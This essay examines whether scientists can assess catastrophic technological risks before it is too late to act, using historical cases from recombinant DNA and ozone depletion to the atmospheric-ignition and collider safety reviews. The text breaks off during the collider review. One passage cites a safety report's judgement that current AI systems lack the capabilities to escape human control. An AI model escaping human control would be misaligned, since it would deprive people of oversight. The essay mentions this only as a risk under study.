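# Can Scientists Judge the Risks of Advanced Technology in Time?

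## What does it mean to judge a technology's risk in time?

Risk assessment means estimating what harm an activity could do and how likely that harm is. For most technologies, assessors can draw on experience. Engineers know roughly how often airliners crash, for example, from investigations of past crashes. But scientists and philosophers have warned that nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence (AI) could harm humanity as a whole, and assessors cannot wait for several such disasters to estimate how likely they are. They have to judge these technologies beforehand, from theory, partial tests and expert opinion, and early enough to change what people do.

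### Existential risk and seriousness

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grades risks by how many people a harm would reach (scope), how badly it would hurt each of them (intensity), and how likely it is (probability). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term for any risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Bostrom did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons as an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

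Seriousness here means how probable a harm is, how bad it would be, and how soon it could come. The definition of an existential risk already specifies how bad the harm would be, so scientists still have to judge whether it can happen, how probable it is, and when it could happen. Each question depends on different evidence. If a law of physics rules an event out, scientists don't need to estimate its probability or timing. A single laboratory result may prove that an event is possible without making its probability any clearer.

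Once the United States and the Soviet Union had built large arsenals, an all-out nuclear war between them was plainly possible, but its probability was much less clear. Bostrom relates that President Kennedy at one point put it between one in three and even, while the mathematician John von Neumann, an architect of early American nuclear strategy, reportedly called such a war absolutely certain. As Bostrom reports them, neither remark included a date. Timing is also hard to judge for AI. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged from evidence published before December 2025 that the systems of the day lacked the capabilities to escape human control. They also found it plausible that progress to 2030 could stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, so they could say very little about when systems might gain those capabilities.

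Judging a risk in time also means judging it with the knowledge available then. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people who do not know whether an act is dangerous can only go by their best current estimate. On this view, a harmless outcome does not prove that the worry was foolish or that going ahead was wise.

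### The timing condition

A correct answer can still arrive too late. Let J be the time scientists need to reach a judgement, A the time that governments, firms or laboratories need to act on it, and H the time until either the harm itself or an irreversible commitment to it, whichever comes first. The judgement is in time only if

J + A < H.

The practical time scale, H − A, is the time in which a judgement can still change what is done, so the study has to be finished within that time.

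The condition includes irreversible commitment because the last chance to act may pass long before anyone is hurt. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. A journal soon published the work, and after that nobody could have taken the information back, even if they later judged it dangerous. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight AI model after release, since anyone may download its trained parameters.

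The condition is hard to meet when a technology improves quickly. If a measure of its capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At the four-month rate, that length would grow about 1.3-fold during a six-week review and about 23-fold during an 18-month study. At the seven-month rate, it would grow about 6-fold over the 18 months.

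If danger begins at ten times today's level, growth reaches it after about 13 months at the faster rate and about 23 months at the slower one. The 18-month study would finish about five months too late at the faster rate. At the slower rate it would leave about five months for A, which is a short time for a legislature. The six-week review would leave about a year at the faster rate.

In this example, a system that can handle tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous, and in practice nobody knows beforehand where the threshold lies. A six-week study also produces much less evidence than an 18-month one. But the arithmetic does show that a slow study of a fast-moving technology describes a version that its developers have already moved past. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this as their reason for publishing an update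 between yearly editions of the safety report. Besides studying the technology faster, people can shorten A by preparing their response in advance, or lengthen H by slowing the technology.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people do not yet know what it will do. Its effects become clear through wide use, and by then companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change.

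In the timing condition, A grows while the scientists are still working on J. By the time a ten-year study is finished, ten years have been used up and it has become much harder for society to act on the findings.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. This is sensible for most technologies, but it fails for existential risks because, as Bostrom argues, nobody can learn from the error.

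The record of the past half century contradicts the strongest form of the dilemma, which would make all control of technology futile. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviewed about four decades of environmental and safety regulation to find out where the dilemma holds. He treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, each able to make up for weakness in the other.

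Scientists may understand a technology's risks well even when it is new. A novel factory process or engine still emits substances whose behaviour chemists understand, so regulators can foresee the damage before the technology matures. Even so, they often act late. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to cut emissions, though they did then catch up.

In other cases, strong control has made up for poor knowledge. Nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a rare failure in a nuclear power station or a civil aviation system, but a limited number of competent organisations run them and build in many layers of protection. Parson finds a more extreme form of the same pattern where the feared harm comes from scientific research itself: the first experiments in splicing DNA, work on making lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, and high-energy particle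 colliders. Experts disagreed about whether these dangers were even worth assessing, but public funders could attach conditions to the work or halt it, and the researchers were a small community that could debate the matter.

Parson argues that the dilemma is most severe when scientists discover a new way that something already in wide use causes harm, as with chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Scientists will inevitably have honest doubts about the new mechanism at first, and the affected industries add less honest ones. Parson expects such discoveries to predict delay better than a technology's newness does. Control is also difficult when the harm depends on how people respond, as with the concern that cheap climate engineering would weaken the will to cut emissions. It is difficult too when one name covers a loose collection of activities, as Parson says of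 AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, because rules based on the name restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work.

Parson does not offer these groups as a strict classification, and the cases he counts as successes deserve somewhat less weight. Late regulation is good enough only if natural systems can tolerate some harm and the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Parson concedes that the absence of disaster from research with a conceivable existential outcome could equally reflect sound assessment or luck. His review gives good reason to reject the claim that control always comes too late, but much less reason to expect that regulating late, as was done with car exhaust, would work for a harm that happens only once.

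### The evidence dilemma

Writers on AI policy now use a related idea, the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must either act before the evidence is clear or wait and risk acting too late. According to Bengio and colleagues, early measures may be ineffective or harmful and can become entrenched, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The United Nations panel, a body of 40 scientists and other experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, emphasizes the risk of delay. Governments need evidence for consequential decisions, the panel writes, but by the time the evidence exists "it might be too late to make them".

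UN News (2026) summarised the panel's point slightly differently, saying that by the time enough data exists, the technology may already have changed. This is a separate failure from having the right evidence too late to use it. There is still time to act, but the evidence concerns an older system, so acting on it may solve a problem that is no longer current.

The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma overlap but differ. In the Collingridge dilemma, the obstacle is dependence on the technology, which builds up through use, often over many years. The evidence dilemma can arise without such dependence, because capabilities grow faster than researchers can study them. It is also more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues report robust empirical evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, so policymakers can regulate these much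 as they would other known harms. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Existential risks are almost all of this kind.

### Calibration and base rates

When evidence is thin, it matters a great deal how far a stated probability should be trusted. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance and about ten occur, she is well calibrated at that level. A single event can hardly show whether she is, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Extinction forecasts are especially hard to check. Someone who puts the risk at 10% per century gives humanity about a 99% chance of surviving the next ten years, and someone who puts it at 0.1% gives about 99.99%, so surviving those years would barely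 favour either forecast. Betting doesn't help either because, as Bostrom remarks, nobody who bet on human extinction could collect.

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. It is usually the best place to start a forecast. An insurer, for example, begins with the accident rate for drivers of a certain age and then considers the individual driver. An unprecedented event has no base rate. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, notes that existential risks are unprecedented by definition, since they allow no meaningful recovery. The probability of an event can be above zero even if it has never happened. Eighty years without an event are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a constant probability of almost 4% a year. Forecasters therefore use related cases. Smaller meteor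 impacts help to estimate the chance of a species-destroying one, and the extinction of other species shows that extinction is at least possible. For a new technology, deciding which cases are related takes judgement, and two careful people may choose different cases and reach very different estimates.

### False alarms and missed dangers

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at the University of Cambridge, began from the difficulty of judging how dangerous a technology might be. The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, proposed it in 2012. On its website, quoted in the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, they conceded that nobody could easily say how serious the dangers were, and added that this "in itself seems a cause for concern" when so much could be lost. BioEdge's *Universal bereavement,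 an inspiring achievement* quotes Price making a similar point, that dismissing the risks is dangerous because we know neither how serious they are nor their time scale.

Ignorance about a danger is a good reason to research it when the possible loss is enormous and the honest range of estimates is wide, because finding out would be valuable and a few salaries cost little. It is a much weaker argument that the risk is high, since ignorance is not evidence of danger and many imaginary dangers are also hard to assess. The founders mostly seem to have been arguing for research. In the announcement from the University of Cambridge, Price granted that nobody could predict such outcomes with certainty and asked for a small share of intellectual effort. He added that if significant risks exist, there is a further danger that serious people won't study them because they sound too much like science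 fiction.

Research takes few resources, but restricting a technology may have serious drawbacks, and an assessor judging whether a restriction is needed can err in two ways. The first is a false alarm, which leads people to restrict a safe technology. They lose its benefits, which for AI may include better medicine and faster science, and they may be left with a poor rule that is hard to repeal. Scientists who raised the alarm also lose credibility that they may need later. The second error is to miss a danger, so that people proceed with a harmful technology, and if the harm is existential, they cannot correct the mistake later.

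Suppose that a precaution costs C and would fully prevent a loss L, which otherwise has probability p. The precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/L. When the loss is a thousand times the cost, a probability above one in a thousand is enough. This is why proof of danger is too high a standard for grave risks. But if L is the whole human future, C/L is close to zero, and almost any story about extinction would justify almost any restriction. The estimate of p then needs support beyond the fact that nobody has ruled the story out, and the precaution needs its own assessment, since it can also do harm.

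Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a precaution was needed. Parson reports that after the reactor failures at Fukushima in 2011, projected deaths from public exposure to radiation round to zero, while the disruption of the evacuation killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. Exposures were so low partly because the authorities had moved people away, so these figures alone cannot show that the evacuation was a false alarm.

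## How long did earlier scientific judgements take, and did they hold?

The dates of five past warnings by scientists about new technologies give some idea of how long experts take to judge a grave danger and how long others then take to act. The warnings concerned gene splicing, the ozone layer, the climate after a nuclear war, self-replicating nanotechnology and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In this section, a collective judgement means an assessment by a group of experts, not the paper or letter that first raised the alarm.

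### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut pieces of DNA out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another. They usually multiplied the joined molecules, called recombinant DNA, inside the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. Biologists therefore feared that genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape from the laboratory and spread.

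According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the first warning came privately in June 1971, when a young researcher named Robert Pollack phoned Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, and urged him not to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The public warning came two years later from a conference on nucleic acids, held in New Hampshire from 11 to 15 June 1973, where a majority of those present voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences. The co-chairmen, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked the Academy to set up a committee to study the problem and, if necessary, recommend guidelines.

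Berg chaired the committee, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* traces its open letter to a small meeting he convened in April 1974. *Science* published the letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), on 26 July. It called on scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but as far as anyone can tell, they all complied.

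The moratorium began 13 months after the public warning, before any group had assessed the danger in detail. Postponing the most worrying experiments lengthened H in the timing condition, giving the biologists time to work out which ones were safe.

About 150 people met for three days in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to do this. They had hardly any data. In Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers conceded that early risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive". The participants did not try to calculate the probability of an accident. They ranked experiments by how much harm each might plausibly do and matched every rank to a level of containment:

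- Minimal-risk work needed only the ordinary hygiene of a clinical laboratory, such as lab coats and no eating.
- Low-risk work also needed restricted access, and safety cabinets for any step that might produce a fine spray.
- Moderate-risk work needed negative air pressure, to keep microbes from drifting out, and bacteria with little ability to multiply outside the laboratory.
- High-risk work needed air locks, showers and treatment of exhaust air and waste, as well as hosts that researchers had rigorously tested.

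The participants agreed not to do some experiments for the time being, including cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They considered the ranks provisional and expected them to rise or fall with experience.

It took another 16 months to turn this scheme into official rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, had set up an advisory committee in October 1974. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, later wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee finally succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure", meaning that it ranked them by vote. He issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976, before completing the environmental impact statement that critics said the law required. He feared that scientists would soon stop keeping to the voluntary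 agreement, and several communities were threatening to pass their own rules or bans.

Within six months, by Fredrickson's own account, the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few specialists in infection, who better understood how unlikely the common laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. However, NIH had included no procedure for changing the rules. The guidelines hardly changed while officials worked through public hearings and two lawsuits, and Congress considered a dozen bills. The relaxed version took effect on 2 January 1979. NIH therefore took about two years to loosen the rules after the need was clear, roughly as long as scientists and officials had taken to get from the moratorium to the original rules.

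Later changes to the guidelines were faster because the 1979 version included a procedure for revision. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, lists two relaxations in 1980 and a third in July 1981. The third exempted research with K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

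Twenty years later, *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that researchers had carried out millions of experiments without incident. It added that, by then, the "overwhelming assessment" was that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. The participants at Asilomar had therefore overestimated the danger. But they had also judged that research should go ahead under strict rules, which biologists should relax as they learned more, and this approach worked.

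Berg and Singer were defending a process they had led, and the safe record of the first few years is partly due to the precautions. The later record is better evidence that recombinant DNA experiments were safe, because by 1995 most were unregulated and some had become high-school exercises.

The good record also covers only accidents. The organisers kept biological warfare and human gene therapy off the agenda, which Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, counts among the meeting's main faults. According to Johnson, the NIH committee decided in June 1982 against a ban on using the technique for biological weapons, because the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered it. That treaty had no means of inspection, and the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly running a very large biological weapons programme at the time.

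### Ozone depletion

In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the journal *Nature*. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans because they react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland realised that for the same reason CFCs would survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

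Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys ozone, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Twenty-seven months later, in September 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences gave the first major collective judgement. Its experts confirmed the mechanism and estimated that continued emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually remove about 7% of the world's ozone, with a plausible range of 2% to 20%. In March 1978, American regulators banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. Other uses kept growing, and the Academy kept revising its estimate of the eventual loss as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The estimate rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

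Experts had become steadily less worried by May 1985, when Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. The models dealt mainly with reactions between gases, but thin clouds form in the stratosphere during the cold, dark Antarctic winter, and fast reactions take place on the surfaces of their particles. These reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that release active chlorine as soon as the sun returns in spring. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, and research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 strongly supported it.

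Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had published the results of those flights. At first the treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also provided for regular scientific reviews, and in 1990 and 1992 governments tightened it to a complete phase-out. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level around 2066.

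Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs destroy ozone, but the Academy did not predict where the damage would be worst. Its range of 2% to 20% allowed for uncertainty about known reactions, but a range calculated this way could not cover a kind of reaction that was missing from the models. This is an example of model error, in which the theory or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong. The Academy underestimated the damage, whereas the scientists at Asilomar had overestimated the risk, so first judgements do not always exaggerate.

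### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight long enough to ruin harvests around the world. Paul Crutzen and John Birks first calculated in 1982 that fires after a nuclear war might darken the sky for weeks. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first estimate of the effect on climate. They found that a major war could lower temperatures in the middle of continents to between −15 °C and −25 °C. Their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans.

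The first reviews of nuclear winter were ready by 1985. A committee of the US National Research Council found a clear possibility of severe effects across the northern temperate zone, but considered the uncertainties too large for a firm prediction. An international scientific committee known as SCOPE concluded the same year that failed harvests could kill more people than the explosions. Later estimates moved in both directions. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that showed much milder cooling, because the oceans kept the land warmer and rain washed out some of the smoke. From 2007 onwards, Alan Robock, Brian Toon and colleagues found with newer climate models that smoke could stay in the stratosphere for years, so that even a regional war between India and Pakistan might damage harvests worldwide. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos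 National Laboratory that had simulated the fires themselves found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere.

The US National Academies returned to the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). They examined each step from the choice of targets, through fires, soot and climate, to crops and people, and found large gaps in knowledge. Scientists still don't know well how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce or how much of it would reach the stratosphere. Better climate models can't settle these questions, because they take the amount of soot as an input.

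After 43 years, the cautious judgement of 1985 still holds: nuclear winter could be catastrophic, and nobody can say reliably how large the effect would be. It is harder to show that the judgement led to action. American and Soviet leaders later cut their arsenals, and some of them mentioned nuclear winter, but they had many other reasons. It is also impossible to say how much time the scientists had, since a nuclear war could have begun in any of those years.

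### Self-replicating nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler warned about nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become about 69 billion (2³⁶) in ten hours. Drexler suggested that such machines, if they escaped, might consume plants and animals faster than anything could stop them. People came to call this outcome "grey goo".

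For years, mostly enthusiasts discussed the idea. In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a large audience in *Wired* magazine and argued that researchers should give up some lines of work. In June 2003, the British government asked two academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to study nanotechnology. They reported in July 2004 that they had found no evidence that anyone would build mechanical self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They advised regulators to look at manufactured nanoparticles, which were already on sale and might be toxic. A few weeks before the report, Drexler himself had argued in a paper with Chris Phoenix that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators and that an accident of this kind was unlikely.

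Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, accept most of this. They write that the time for self-replicating machinery "may never come" and that existing products mainly raise questions of toxicity. But they object that the danger does not depend on Drexler's machines. Engineers increasingly want to start processes that organise themselves, as when a team in Israel used DNA to assemble transistors in a test tube in 2003. Those who succeed may be unable to predict the result. Dupuy and Grinbaum also doubt that more research always reduces uncertainty, because it can reveal unsuspected complications. The history of ozone supports this second point. However, they name no particular way for a nanomachine to do harm, so their argument is a better reason to watch the field than to doubt what the academies said about grey goo.

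The academies' judgement has held for 22 years, but it covered only the foreseeable future, so people will have to renew it from time to time. A finding that something breaks a law of physics would be more durable.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against building a bacterium with all these molecules reversed, and supported the warning with a technical report of about 300 pages.

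Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. These defences might fail against a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would have the wrong shape. If it could live on nutrients without handedness, it might spread through people, animals and plants. The authors judged that such an organism was at least a decade away and would need large investments. They recommended that nobody try to make one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Several of them had previously worked towards making mirror cells.

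One of the five themes at the February 2025 meeting marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary was whether to ban mirror-life research or find a responsible way to do it, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. The Biosafety Now newsletter *spineless again* claims that participants broadly agreed on red lines around mirror life, but it is a campaigning publication and weak evidence of what a large meeting thought. The discussions led to 27 published statements on biotechnology in general, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Further meetings on mirror life followed in Paris and Manchester that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium.

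Scientists disagree mainly about how early the research should stop. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machine that makes proteins in cells, could produce them in quantity, but it would also be a large step towards a complete mirror cell. Some researchers therefore want to stop before building the ribosome. Others object that this would sacrifice real medicines to prevent a danger that people may never be able to create. It's also uncertain how well a mirror bacterium would grow in nature, where much of the food has the wrong handedness, and no one can test this directly without making the organism.

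### The intervals compared

In the table, the times in brackets run from the first public warning.

| Case | First public warning | First collective judgement | Action | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | June 1973 | February 1975 (1 year 8 months) | Moratorium, July 1974 (1 year 1 month); NIH guidelines, June 1976 (3 years) | Looser rules from January 1979 (5 years 7 months) |
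| Ozone depletion | June 1974 | September 1976 (2 years 3 months) | US spray-can ban, March 1978 (3 years 9 months); Montreal Protocol, September 1987 (13 years 3 months) | Antarctic hole, May 1985 (10 years 11 months) |
| Nuclear winter | 1982 | 1985 (about 3 years) | None clearly due to the warning | Milder estimates in 1986, graver ones from 2007; still unsettled in 2025 (43 years) |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | 1986 | July 2004 (about 18 years) | None against replicators | None so far |
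| Mirror life | December 2024 | December 2024 (none) | Call for a voluntary halt, December 2024 (none) | Too early to say |

These intervals depend on where one starts counting. The recombinant DNA judgement took two years longer if counted from Pollack's phone call. The nanotechnology judgement came only four years after Joy's article. The mirror-life judgement seems immediate because the danger was assessed before the warning was published, but John Bohannon had already described mirror cells as a possible catastrophe in *Wired* in 2010. If that article counts as the first warning, the judgement took 14 years.

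### What made some judgements quick

For recombinant DNA, ozone and nuclear winter, experts reached a first collective judgement within about two to three years. The three subjects have little in common, so this may be how long it takes to notice a warning, appoint a group and write a report. The British academies finished their report in 13 months, but no government had asked them for one in the previous 17 years.

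The time people took to act varied much more. Biologists stopped their experiments 13 months after the public warning, while governments needed 13 years to agree on a treaty about CFCs. The main difference was who had to act. The people worried about recombinant DNA were the people doing the work, and most of the American ones depended on a single funder. Molina and Rowland could only try to persuade governments and an industry with factories and customers in many countries. The scientists who studied nuclear winter had no control over nuclear weapons. Having a small community in control of the work therefore seems to shorten A more than J, as Parson's review would suggest.

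In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg attributes the quick agreement partly to scientists raising the alarm about their own work, which won them public trust, and settling the matter before a determined opposition could form. They also had a strong motive to agree, because otherwise someone else might have written the rules. Berg doubts that the same kind of meeting could resolve disputes over embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops, where money and religious or ethical convictions divide people.

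The field already had some commercial involvement in 1975. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that company representatives attended Asilomar, and Herbert Boyer, whose experiments had helped to start the debate, co-founded the biotechnology firm Genentech in 1976. But there was no large industry yet, and most firms later followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Berg thought this had been important, and Portside quotes him as saying in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". The ozone treaty shows that this is too strong, because governments did regulate a profitable industry, though late. It helped that a fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and expected to be able to sell substitutes.

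Being able to test a mechanism in existing laboratories seems to affect how soon scientists correct a mistaken judgement more than how soon they reach a first one. Experiments on weakened bacteria, together with the growing safety record, let biologists correct their estimate within a few years. Chemists could measure how chlorine reacts with ozone and, once the ozone hole appeared, take measurements from aircraft flown through it. Scientists can't burn cities to measure the soot, and the argument about nuclear winter has continued for more than forty years. Mirror life is in between, because scientists can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules but can't safely find out how a whole mirror bacterium would behave.

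### How much five cases can prove

Five cases are enough to disprove some sweeping claims, but claims about what usually happens need much more evidence. The recombinant DNA case shows that scientists can stop their own work before anyone has been hurt, and the ozone case shows that a competent panel can be right about a mechanism and still miss its worst effect.

These five are not a random sample. People remember them because someone gave a clear warning and others took it up. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls Asilomar's reputation "near-mythic", and episodes gain that kind of reputation by turning out well. A list that included leaded petrol would look much worse. Public health experts warned against it in the 1920s, but most rich countries began to remove it only in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021. The list also leaves out dangers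 that nobody noticed in time to give a warning, and it could not include a case that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

The possible causes of a quick judgement are also hard to separate. With recombinant DNA, a small community controlled the work, little money was at stake, and scientists could test the hazard. Five cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most, or whether a field with only one of them would act quickly. Mirror life may eventually help separate them, because it has a small research community and little money at stake but no safe way to test the whole organism.

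None of the five cases has so far ended in a global catastrophe. Even if they were independent and randomly sampled, that record would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of catastrophe as high as 45% in each.

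## Can calculation from known science show that a technology is safe?

Past cases put only a weak limit on the danger from a new technology, so scientists have sometimes tried to calculate the danger from known scientific laws. Physicists did this for the first atomic bombs and later for two particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light.

### Igniting the atmosphere

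In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might start nuclear fusion. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), he thought hydrogen in air and water might fuse into helium and release enough energy for the reaction to spread. The bomb project's physicists convinced themselves by calculation that this would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, 13 months after the test. Hackaday wrongly dates the report to some months before the test.

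A nuclear fire can spread only if the reactions in each newly heated region produce energy faster than the region loses it. The three physicists concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and reacts more readily than oxygen. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) when they reacted. Physicists use this unit for temperature as well as energy. The main loss comes from very hot electrons, which give off radiation. Air is so transparent that the radiation escapes instead of keeping the region hot. The safety factor is

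S = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production,

and as long as S stays above 1, the fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the rate. Even then, S stayed above 1 at every temperature. According to the abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". But S fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

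The physicists found this thin margin worrying, but they had two more reasons for confidence. First, to start a fire at that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. This would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even if all of it burned and all the energy went into the air. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Second, the hot electrons in a larger fireball would also lose energy to the light passing through it.

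They left some questions open. The reaction might burn in a more complicated way than they had assumed. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. They thought further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The report contains no probability of disaster, as the physicist Adrian Kent confirmed when he looked for the origin of a famous figure. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) relates that Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime plutonium research in Chicago, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. He said calculation had put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Kent through a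 colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe thought that giving a probability made no sense because the conditions for a runaway reaction could not arise.

### The first collider review

The next major case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory built on Long Island to collide gold nuclei. In the summer of 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but mentioned another hypothetical danger, a particle called a strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that his reply brought a surge of questions from the media. Brookhaven's director appointed Wilczek and three other physicists to investigate. They finished by the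 end of September, in less than three months and before the experiments began.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a revised version of the panel's report, considered three dangers. For black holes, they used the ratio

k = 2GM/Rc²,

where M is the mass packed into a region of size R, G is the strength of gravity and c is the speed of light. A black hole forms when k reaches about 1. Even with generous assumptions, k came to 10⁻²² at RHIC.

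Another fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent collision might then start a bubble of more stable vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Theory alone was less reassuring on this point, so the panel turned to cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space and collide with one another and with planets and stars. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already occurred in the part of the universe whose past could have affected us, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹. Since no bubble had reached us, the panel put the chance that RHIC would start one below 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶ if only the rarer collisions between very heavy nuclei counted.

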